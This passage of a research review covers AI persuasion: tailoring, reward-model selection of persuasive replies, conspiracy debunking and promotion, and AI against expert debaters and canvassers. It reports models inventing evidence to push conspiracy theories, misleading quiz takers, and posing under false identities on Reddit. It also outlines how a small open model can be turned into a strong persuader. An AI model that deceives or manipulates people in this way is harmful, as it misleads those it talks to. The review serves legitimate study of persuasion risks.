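Teeny and Matz objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts, when psychological traits would have worked better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that party, age and race strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can actually obtain them. The type of data also doesn't predict which studies find a gain from tailoring. Salvi and colleagues found one using demographics, while the UK researchers found almost none when they gave the model each participant's initial rating and their explanation of it.

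The model may also have used the personal information poorly. Hackenburg and Margetts acknowledge that their messages were only slightly personalised. Readers of a tailored message were only 4 points more likely to say it would persuade people somewhat similar to themselves. They also suspect that GPT-4 reduced groups to stereotypes. When Matz and colleagues tried full personality profiles, ChatGPT added one trait after another instead of combining them, so the researchers used one trait per person. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the vague instruction to "astutely use this information". But vague instructions cannot explain the small gain in the UK, where one method used a reward model trained on personal data to pick the reply most likely to persuade each individual.

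Dialogue doesn't explain the difference between the positive and negative results either, since Salvi and colleagues and the UK researchers both used it. It may reduce the advantage of personal data, because a user who argues back reveals their objections within a few messages, and a chatbot given no personal data can then tailor its replies to those objections.

Chance and which outcome was measured explain more of the disagreement. The clearest gains are in ratings of adverts, and the gain in debates comes from a small experiment whose estimate could easily be several times too high. A small true benefit from tailoring would fit nearly all of these results. It would also fit the forecasting evidence, because models predict fairly well what convinces most people but rather poorly how one person differs from the rest.

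Wrong guesses about a person can also make a message less persuasive. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, false tailoring halved a message's effect. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly personalised appeals did better in only one. A chatbot that has to infer a user's traits could therefore lose more from wrong guesses than it gains from correct ones. The experiments above mostly avoided this risk by having people fill in a form.

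### What nobody has tested

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most research on persuasion by language models still uses one message for everyone. The closest thing to a test of long-term memory in chatbots is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another group's received a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third group's received neither.

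Participants noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more impossible suggestions from it. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take its advice than the control group. The rate at which people disclosed personal information rose faster when the chatbot remembered them, and they accepted more of its plausible suggestions in a final task. Memory may explain both results, but they come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of comparisons, so they need repeating. The chatbot was also designed to give advice, not to persuade people of a position chosen in advance.

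No experiment covered here gave a persuader months of a user's stored conversations. The small gains from demographics and questionnaires are a poor guide to that case, because a long chat history contains different information. In the data that Ahn and colleagues analysed, a person's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the stable question-specific variation, compared with about 10% for a model working from a general description. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may already have told it what they think about leaving their job and which arguments they have rejected. A proper test would compare persuaders given the user's own history, a stranger's history or no history, and would measure whether people changed their minds, not whether they liked the message.

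## What changes opinions and what changes actions

Personalisation added less than half a point in the large UK experiments, so something else must explain why some chatbots were much more persuasive than others. Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the model, its training, its instructions and the format of the message in these experiments. They ran three studies with 76,977 people and 19 language models between December 2024 and May 2025. They extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages and had another model check each one against the web.

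| Change | Average gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word text | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.6 points |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
| A reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.3 points |
| A reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.6 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
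| Personalisation | 0.4 points |

The gain from conversation has at least two possible causes, and the comparison doesn't separate them. A chatbot can answer objections, which a fixed text cannot, and it also writes far more than 200 words over seven exchanges.

### Model size

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computation used to train it, which varied more than ten-thousandfold across models. Companies post-train their commercial models in different and undisclosed ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. The researchers therefore gave a set of open models identical conversational training. Among these models, persuasion rose by 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in computation.

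Among models that their developers had post-trained, size made no reliable difference to persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, which are both probably much larger. In a direct comparison, it moved opinion 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If the two versions differ only in post-training, as the researchers believe, then OpenAI's changes to post-training added slightly more than the 3.2 points expected from a hundredfold increase in computation on the overall trend. OpenAI has not published its models' sizes, so the size comparisons rest on outside estimates.

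### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. The method that worked was using a reward model to choose each reply from a set of drafts. They built the reward model by training a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would shift. In the third study, they raised the number of drafts per reply from 12 to 20.

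Choosing among drafts doesn't change the chatbot itself, so the gain depends on how much the drafts differ. If their true effects follow a normal distribution and the reward model ranks them perfectly, the best of 12 drafts will be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the average draft, and the best of 20 about 1.9. A real reward model makes mistakes, so the gain is smaller. If the drafts are nearly identical, even a perfect ranking achieves little. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that this is why commercial models, whose answers tend to be more consistent, gained so little.

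Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, benefited most. It went from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is apparently the increase of "as much as 51%" in Hackenburg and colleagues' abstract. Someone without a large computing budget could therefore build a strong persuader outside any company's safeguards, although they would first need tens of thousands of conversations with known results.

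Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.3 points, which was not significant. One possible reason is that a conversation can produce a large change because the person was easy to persuade. A model learns nothing useful from copying such a conversation, whereas a reward model is also trained on the conversations that failed.

### Facts and other strategies

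Each chatbot received one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were instructions to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values ("moral reframing"), or to draw out the person's views before arguing ("deep canvassing"). The most effective prompt was an instruction to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, a 27% gain over the basic prompt's 8.3. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

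Prompts that led to more fact-checkable claims were generally more persuasive. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation across all the experimental conditions. Such a link makes sense because people usually cannot dispute a claim on the spot if they have never heard it, and someone who rejects one claim may still accept the next. A chatbot can also produce a specific answer to almost any objection within seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues thought this speed might let AI overtake even elite human persuaders, and later tested this idea against champion debaters.

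But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Using a reward model to choose replies added 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 points, yet persuasion rose by 2.3 points. The reward model was probably selecting replies with better claims or better wording. The researchers also randomized the prompts, not the claims, and a prompt to use evidence may also change a chatbot's tone and confidence.

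### The cost in accuracy

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, meaning they scored above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The automated scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages (r = 0.84). Accuracy was lower in the most persuasive settings. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. That version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the older, less persuasive version.

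The researchers then picked the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, given the model, prompt and training. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in an average conversation. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

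The falsehoods were probably a by-product of the method, not the reason it worked. A model required to supply 20 facts may run out of well-documented ones and start making them up. Across the experiments, conditions with a larger share of inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Imitation training raised the accuracy of the open models' claims by 4.9 points without making the models less persuasive, so accuracy and persuasiveness don't always conflict.

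Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make things up, and it did not become more persuasive. This is only weak evidence that invented facts don't help, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by just 2.5 percentage points. Anthropic's earlier study of written arguments suggests the opposite, since the prompt that allowed invented facts produced the most persuasive texts.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

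Many psychologists thought facts could do little to change belief in conspiracy theories, because such beliefs meet a need for certainty or belonging. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a statement, which participants rated from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The model then spent three rounds responding to each person's evidence, while a control group discussed something unrelated.

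Compared with the control group, belief fell by 16.8 points in the first study and 12.3 in the second, a reduction of about 20%. In the first study, the effect had not significantly faded after two months. The effect on political opinions faded much faster in the UK experiments, where less than half of it remained after one month.

The exact figures came into question in 2026, when the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers and still show a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk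 conspiracy theories* that he and his students had also reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes one at a time to find out why the conversations work. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| The chatbot informs but does not try to persuade | 11.6 points |
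| Replies about half as long | 13.8 points |
| Participants know that it will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| No evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the version without evidence or reasoning differed clearly from the standard one. The other comparisons could reliably detect only differences of 6 to 7 points or more, which is over half the standard effect, so secrecy or a friendly framing may still add to the effect. The results for shorter replies are also evidence against a simple rule that more claims persuade more. These replies contained a third fewer claims (17.7 instead of 26.2), which at 0.3 points per claim should have made them about 2.6 points less effective. The estimate was instead 2.7 points more effective, with an interval from 1.5 less to 6.9 more.

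In a second experiment, a single message that answered the reader's stated reasons had 79% of the effect of a full conversation (95% interval 58% to 101%). Conversation seems to matter less here than it did in the UK experiments, perhaps because the message already addressed the reader's own evidence.

A list of facts reduces belief in conspiracy theories much less than a conversation with a chatbot does. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with the model reduced belief by about 7 points compared with a neutral chat, and by about 6 compared with a list of the known facts. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model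 relied less on evidence than it does with older theories. It more often asked people what would change their minds, or pointed out that missing information is not proof of a plot.

The debunking conversations had mixed effects on beliefs about later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police charged another man with trying to kill him. People who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about this second case would be hidden. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no significant effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

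Similar conversations have weakened beliefs tied to politics and prejudice. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), they reduced belief in election fraud among Republicans. Fact-checking tailored to people's values worked about as well as fact-checking tailored to the information they cited. *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* (Rand) reports that belief fell substantially among 1,224 people who had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

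### Talking people into them

The chatbots in these studies persuaded people by presenting evidence, but the researchers had always told them to argue against the conspiracy theory, so the results don't show that AI persuasion favours the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for it or against it. Their four studies had 3,996 participants in total.

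Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against, a difference that was not significant. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards was also about equally persuasive in both directions, and participants rated its arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than its arguments against them. Fabricated evidence can persuade as well as real evidence because people can't check it during a conversation.

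This changed when Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it was still less convincing than without the instruction. It persuaded people largely with true statements chosen or arranged to mislead, which a fact-checker who looks at one claim at a time would miss.

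The researchers told four newer models to promote a theory and gave them permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points, and between 41% and 89% of the claims they made for it were false. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. On average, then, the truth had no built-in advantage in persuading people, but developers can give it one through how they train and instruct a model.

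Some results beyond the averages also suggested that truth had an advantage. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Starting ratings averaged 55, though, which left slightly more room to fall than to rise. Corrections also worked very well. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, belief was about 6 points below its original level. But participants received this correction immediately, along with an explicit statement that the chatbot had misled them, and people deceived by a chatbot in ordinary life may get neither.

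Arguing against a conspiracy theory had the clearest advantage over arguing for it when people wrote mock social media posts about their theory. Arguing against a theory cut the share of people who would publish a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguing for a theory raised that share by at most 9 points, which was not statistically significant, even with models that had strongly increased belief. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. The posts were hypothetical because the researchers did not want anyone to spread conspiracy theories, but the result suggests that a change in belief does not reliably predict what someone will do.

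### From opinions to signatures

The petition experiments tested this with real actions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults in September 2025 and March 2026. A chatbot instructed not to reveal its aim spent about seven minutes urging each person in the treatment groups to sign a petition, such as one for nuclear disarmament or pig welfare. The control group discussed a neutral topic and then had the same chance to sign.

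The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The second study used newer models, different prompts and some different petitions, so the larger effect doesn't show that chatbots had become more persuasive in six months. Effects on other actions were smaller. In the first study, people gave 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They also made 2.3 more clicks to raise money for it, but this effect was not significant once the researchers excluded the petition on child poverty.

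The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. These figures compare groups, so individuals whose support for the petition rose may still have been more likely to sign.

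The correlations are also imprecise, with 95% intervals running from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 in the first study and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. Random error in each measured effect also pulls such correlations towards zero. Comparing which strategies worked gives stronger evidence of a real difference between opinions and actions.

Instructing the model to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, as in the earlier experiments, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting people to sign, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among all the techniques, raised it the most, by 23.7 points. Conditions in which people said they had learned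 more also changed opinions more (r = 0.87 and 0.85 in the two studies), but they produced no more signatures (r = −0.15 and −0.16).

Hackenburg and colleagues explain this using political science's distinction between persuading people and mobilising them. Suppose one person has no view on pig farming and another already strongly supports the petition. Facts about farming may move the first person from neutral to mildly supportive, which may not be enough to make them sign. The second person has little left to learn, but may sign if someone gets them to turn their support into a plan or a promise.

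The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, and increased signing mostly among people who had. The researchers concluded that this was not merely a ceiling effect, but the analysis was exploratory. The experiments also did not test whether aiming a strategy at the right group would work better than using it on everyone.

The differences between strategies were also modest compared with the effect they all had. The strategy that least increased petition signing still had more than two thirds of the effect of the strongest. Part of that shared effect may come from spending seven minutes on a cause, because the control group had not discussed the petition at all. Adding a group that had a neutral conversation about the same petition would show how much the persuasion itself contributed.

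Signing was also a low-stakes decision, and Hackenburg and colleagues say the results may not extend to more serious ones, such as whether to get vaccinated. They also paid people to talk to the chatbot, whereas a campaign would first have to get people to spend several minutes discussing its cause. That may be harder than finding the right technique.

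## Models compared with expert human persuaders

A campaign can already hire people to change minds, so it matters whether chatbots do it better. Until 2025, the evidence suggested that they did not. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The models' estimated advantage over humans was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a rating scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, even the top of that interval would be an advantage of about 2 points.

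That average covers very different experiments. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. About 76% of the variation between results reflected real differences, not chance. When the researchers analysed several of these differences at once, conversation favoured the models by about half a standard deviation. But the same analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and it found GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The meta-analysis is best read as showing that older models, mostly writing single messages, were about as persuasive as people who were mostly not experts.

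One of the seven studies found a clear advantage for AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued by chat for one of two answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human. The gap was wider when the persuader argued for the wrong answer (45.7% with Claude, 35.4% with a human). People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right, compared with 55% for people Claude was misleading.

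Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question. Most of the decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow its advice afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader did not have this effect. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not significantly outperform the humans overall, although it was better at misleading people.

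Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude won partly by sounding more certain, since it used more words such as "completely" and "totally". These words accounted for about 1.4 points of its roughly 8-point lead. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, and this difference accounted for an estimated 4.8 points. That estimate was not statistically significant, but its interval was wide (−1.4 to 10.9), so Claude may still have won mainly by writing more.

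### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

The humans in the quiz were ordinary people with a financial incentive. To find out whether experts would do better, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. The paper's current title, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limits the claim to text.

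Three of the four experiments measured opinions on ten UK policies, such as abolishing the two-child benefit cap or returning the Parthenon Marbles. Each persuadee chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or with one of several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told the models to focus on providing information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier UK experiments. They didn't tell persuadees whether their partner was human.

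| Human persuaders | Basic pay per hour | Preparation | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
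| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds to change strangers' minds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which policy stances to argue, and the other groups had to use the same ones. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

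The ordinary people competed for £10 bonuses. In each of the other groups, the best four persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which averaged £8 to £10 and was larger the more persuasive they were relative to the AI. The humans are therefore unlikely to have lost for lack of effort.

The coaching tool let debaters chat with their AI opponent, read its instructions and see how much each of their own earlier conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. In a direct comparison, the estimated gain in persuasiveness was 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may have helped a little or not at all.

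Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that any individual person was more persuasive than the AI. Their highest estimate for one person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Their method pulls each estimate towards the group's average, which makes it hard for anyone to stand out. Without that adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everyone were exactly as good as the AI. Most people held between 8 and 25 conversations, too few to measure one person's skill precisely.

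### Speed and quantity

In the first study, debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. At their own pace, the debaters would have needed more than eight minutes to write that much.

Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that this difference in throughput, the rate at which a persuader produces text, explained the AI's lead. In the second study they therefore slowed some of the models down. These models waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words. Models keep to word limits only loosely, so the researchers set a new limit every day:

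new limit = (51 − p × average length so far) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of planned conversations already collected. If replies had averaged 60 words by the halfway point, the limit for the remaining replies would be (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words.

The slowed-down models tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6) and were 4.2 points less persuasive than the same kind of AI at full speed. The researchers randomly assigned persuadees to the fast or slow version, so the comparison is strong evidence that throughput caused the AI's lead over the best human group. It doesn't show whether length or speed mattered more, because the researchers changed both at once.

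They think the AI's advantage comes from fitting more facts into a conversation. The slowed-down models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, whether or not the claims were accurate. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 is associated with about the same gain as going from 20 to 40. After adjustment for the number of claims, the AI was not significantly more persuasive than the humans.

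This part of the explanation is less certain. The 89% describes averages for a few groups, and the number of claims would predict the result of a single conversation much less well. Groups that made more claims also wrote more, and may have sounded more expert. The slow models also changed in other ways. Persuadees rated them about 12 points lower for strength of argument and how much they taught, which fits the explanation, but also 6 to 7 points lower for understanding and enjoyment.

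The tie with the debaters is also hard to explain by the number of claims alone. The reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as models making 12. Perhaps the debaters chose better facts, or persuaded people in ways unrelated to the number of claims.

Information is important in persuasion, but the better-informed side does not necessarily win. Some models made more accurate claims on average than the humans did, and others made far less accurate ones. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, people rated a chatbot as more informative when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one, so people can feel they have learned a lot from false claims.

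Slowing the models may also have weakened another cause of their success. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many people think an AI has no real opinion or cannot change it, so they see little point in arguing.

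Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask persuadees whether they thought they were talking to a human or an AI, because the question could have affected their later conversations. But a 300-word reply in under a second is a strong clue that it came from an AI, and persuadees rated the slowed-down models 7.5 points more human than the full-speed ones. Some people may have argued more with the slow models because they thought they were human. An experiment that varied only the number of claims, keeping length and speed the same, would test more directly whether models persuade by providing more information.

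### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Eighteen canvassers from the same firm, AppcoUK, competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The firm's team had already raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the model to explain what individual donations achieve.

People gave 14.7 percentage points more of their £1 bonus, or about 15p, after talking to Claude than after talking to a canvasser. The first version of the paper, in June, reported a 10.8-point lead and described AI as "nearly 3x more effective" than the canvassers. That ratio compared AI's effect of 17.2 points with the canvassers' 6.4, both measured against a neutral chat. The canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 0 to 12.8 points, so the ratio is far too uncertain to be useful.

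Persuadees also rated Claude higher on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, although the researchers had told Claude to use only one. Claude may have used the others without being asked, or people who enjoyed the conversation may have rated it highly on everything.

The follow-up survey in September 2026, which the researchers had not preregistered, also covered people who had talked to a human persuader. Among those who answered, the human persuaders' effect on opinions had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and the AI's from 12.9 to 1.9, so the AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

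The researchers detected no lasting effect from the donation experiment. When they gave participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, those who had talked to a persuader were not measurably more generous than the control group. This matters less for a charity than for a political campaign, because a charity keeps the money it has already raised.

### Was the contest fair?

The rules of the chat slowed the human debaters, who could not paste in text or begin typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled pasting to prevent the use of AI-written arguments, but a campaign worker who sends text messages can normally paste in prepared answers. Doing the same might have helped the debaters close some of the gap without becoming better at arguing.

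Text favors a fast writer, and canvassers usually work face to face. Nobody has yet run the same contest in speech, which would take away much of the AI's speed advantage because reading a 294-word reply aloud takes about two minutes. If the AI leads mainly because it can say more in the same time, its lead should be smaller in a spoken conversation. People might also respond more to a human's voice or presence, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text.

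The experiment also left out some of the people most likely to beat the models. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than debaters and canvassers. The experiment also didn't include anyone the persuadees already knew and trusted, such as a doctor or an old friend.

As in the petition experiments, the researchers paid people to listen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls this "easy-mode persuasion", because a real canvasser must first stop people from shutting the door. The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, doubts that most people give opposing views 14 minutes of sincere attention in daily life. The human persuaders had equally willing listeners, so these objections don't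 undermine the comparison, but they do limit what we can infer from it about real campaigns.

### Superhuman persuasion

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in 2023 that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Clark discussed the June results in *Import AI 462* under the heading "Superpersuasion" and called them "definitive". He co-founded Anthropic, whose Claude models were the strongest persuaders in the experiments.

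Linch (2026) disagrees in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, ranking current AI somewhere between a median human and a median professional. His definition of persuasion is much broader than what Hackenburg and colleagues measured, and includes building relationships, holding the attention of a mass audience and changing what people want. He gives the experiments less weight because the conversations were contrived and the donations were fractions of a pound.

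But Linch also describes a case where a model did better outside the laboratory. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to change it. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments for such posts, the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich later ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum without telling its users, and the accounts reached about the 98th percentile. Some of them used false identities, including one that posed as a rape victim, so the comparison mixes skill at arguing with willingness to deceive. The result also comes from a forum whose users had asked to be persuaded.

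"Superhuman" is a fair description of the AI's persuasion in short text conversations with willing strangers. The AI was more persuasive than every group of people the researchers recruited, and its speed is a real ability rather than an artifact of the experiment. But the results don't show superhuman persuasion in general. When limited to replies of human length at human speed, the models were only as persuasive as a coached debater, and even at full speed they moved opinion about 4 points more than the best individual did. An advantage of that size could still matter if a campaign used it in millions of conversations.

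## Elections and influence campaigns

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during three national election campaigns, in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. In the American experiment, participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot, and rated the candidates again. The chatbot supported a randomly chosen candidate. The researchers told it whom the participant preferred and instructed it to stay respectful and factual. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to the press release *Artificial intelligence*, from Nature Asia (2025).

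| Election | Participants | Shift among voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate | People who changed their voting intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, November 2024 | 2,306 | 2.3 to 3.9 points | about 1 in 25 |
| Canada, April 2025 | about 1,500 | up to 10 points | about 1 in 10 |
| Poland, May 2025 | about 2,100 | up to 10 points | about 1 in 10 |

In conversations about policy with Americans, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, gives these figures in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* cites her co-author David Rand for the figures on voting intentions. About a third of the American effect remained a month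 later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

The effects in Canada and Poland were about three times as large as those in the United States, perhaps because American voters had less left to learn about Harris and Trump. The result of a smaller experiment fits this explanation. When chatbots argued about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which few people can have had firm views, the effect exceeded 10 points. But that experiment had only about 500 participants, and the three countries also differed in their parties, candidates and timing.

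Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those supporting the opponent, despite the instruction to be factual. Czarnek suspects that the models reproduce an imbalance in what people post online, since earlier research found that right-leaning Americans share more misleading content.

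### Chatbots and campaign adverts

Campaigns already spend heavily on adverts, so a chatbot is useful to them only if it persuades more people for the same money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in survey experiments with 10,417 people. Chatbots running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos of people making the same case, including real campaign adverts.

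Newer models were more persuasive in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models on 19,145 people. Chatbots raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advert of 30 to 60 seconds. They raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advert.

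The minimum-wage comparison is much weaker than the tuition comparison. A technical fault had replaced the advert with a blank page, so the researchers borrowed a result from the 2025 study. They lowered it from 9.7 points to 5.9 to adjust for differences between the two groups of participants. They describe those differences as small, but the adjustment nearly doubled the chatbots' lead, from 3.9 points to 7.7.

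The tuition result is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned people to the advert or the chatbot. But the study compared the two formats as campaigns would use them, so the amount of persuasive content differed. The advert lasted at most a minute, while the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words. The 20.3 points also can't be compared with the 2 to 4 points in the American election experiment, which were measured on a rating scale.

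A second experiment in the 2026 paper used no adverts and compared four models arguing against people's existing views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect (18.7 points) and Grok 4 the smallest (11.8). Instructing the models to use information did not make them more persuasive overall, contrary to the earlier UK results, and it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

### The price of a persuaded voter

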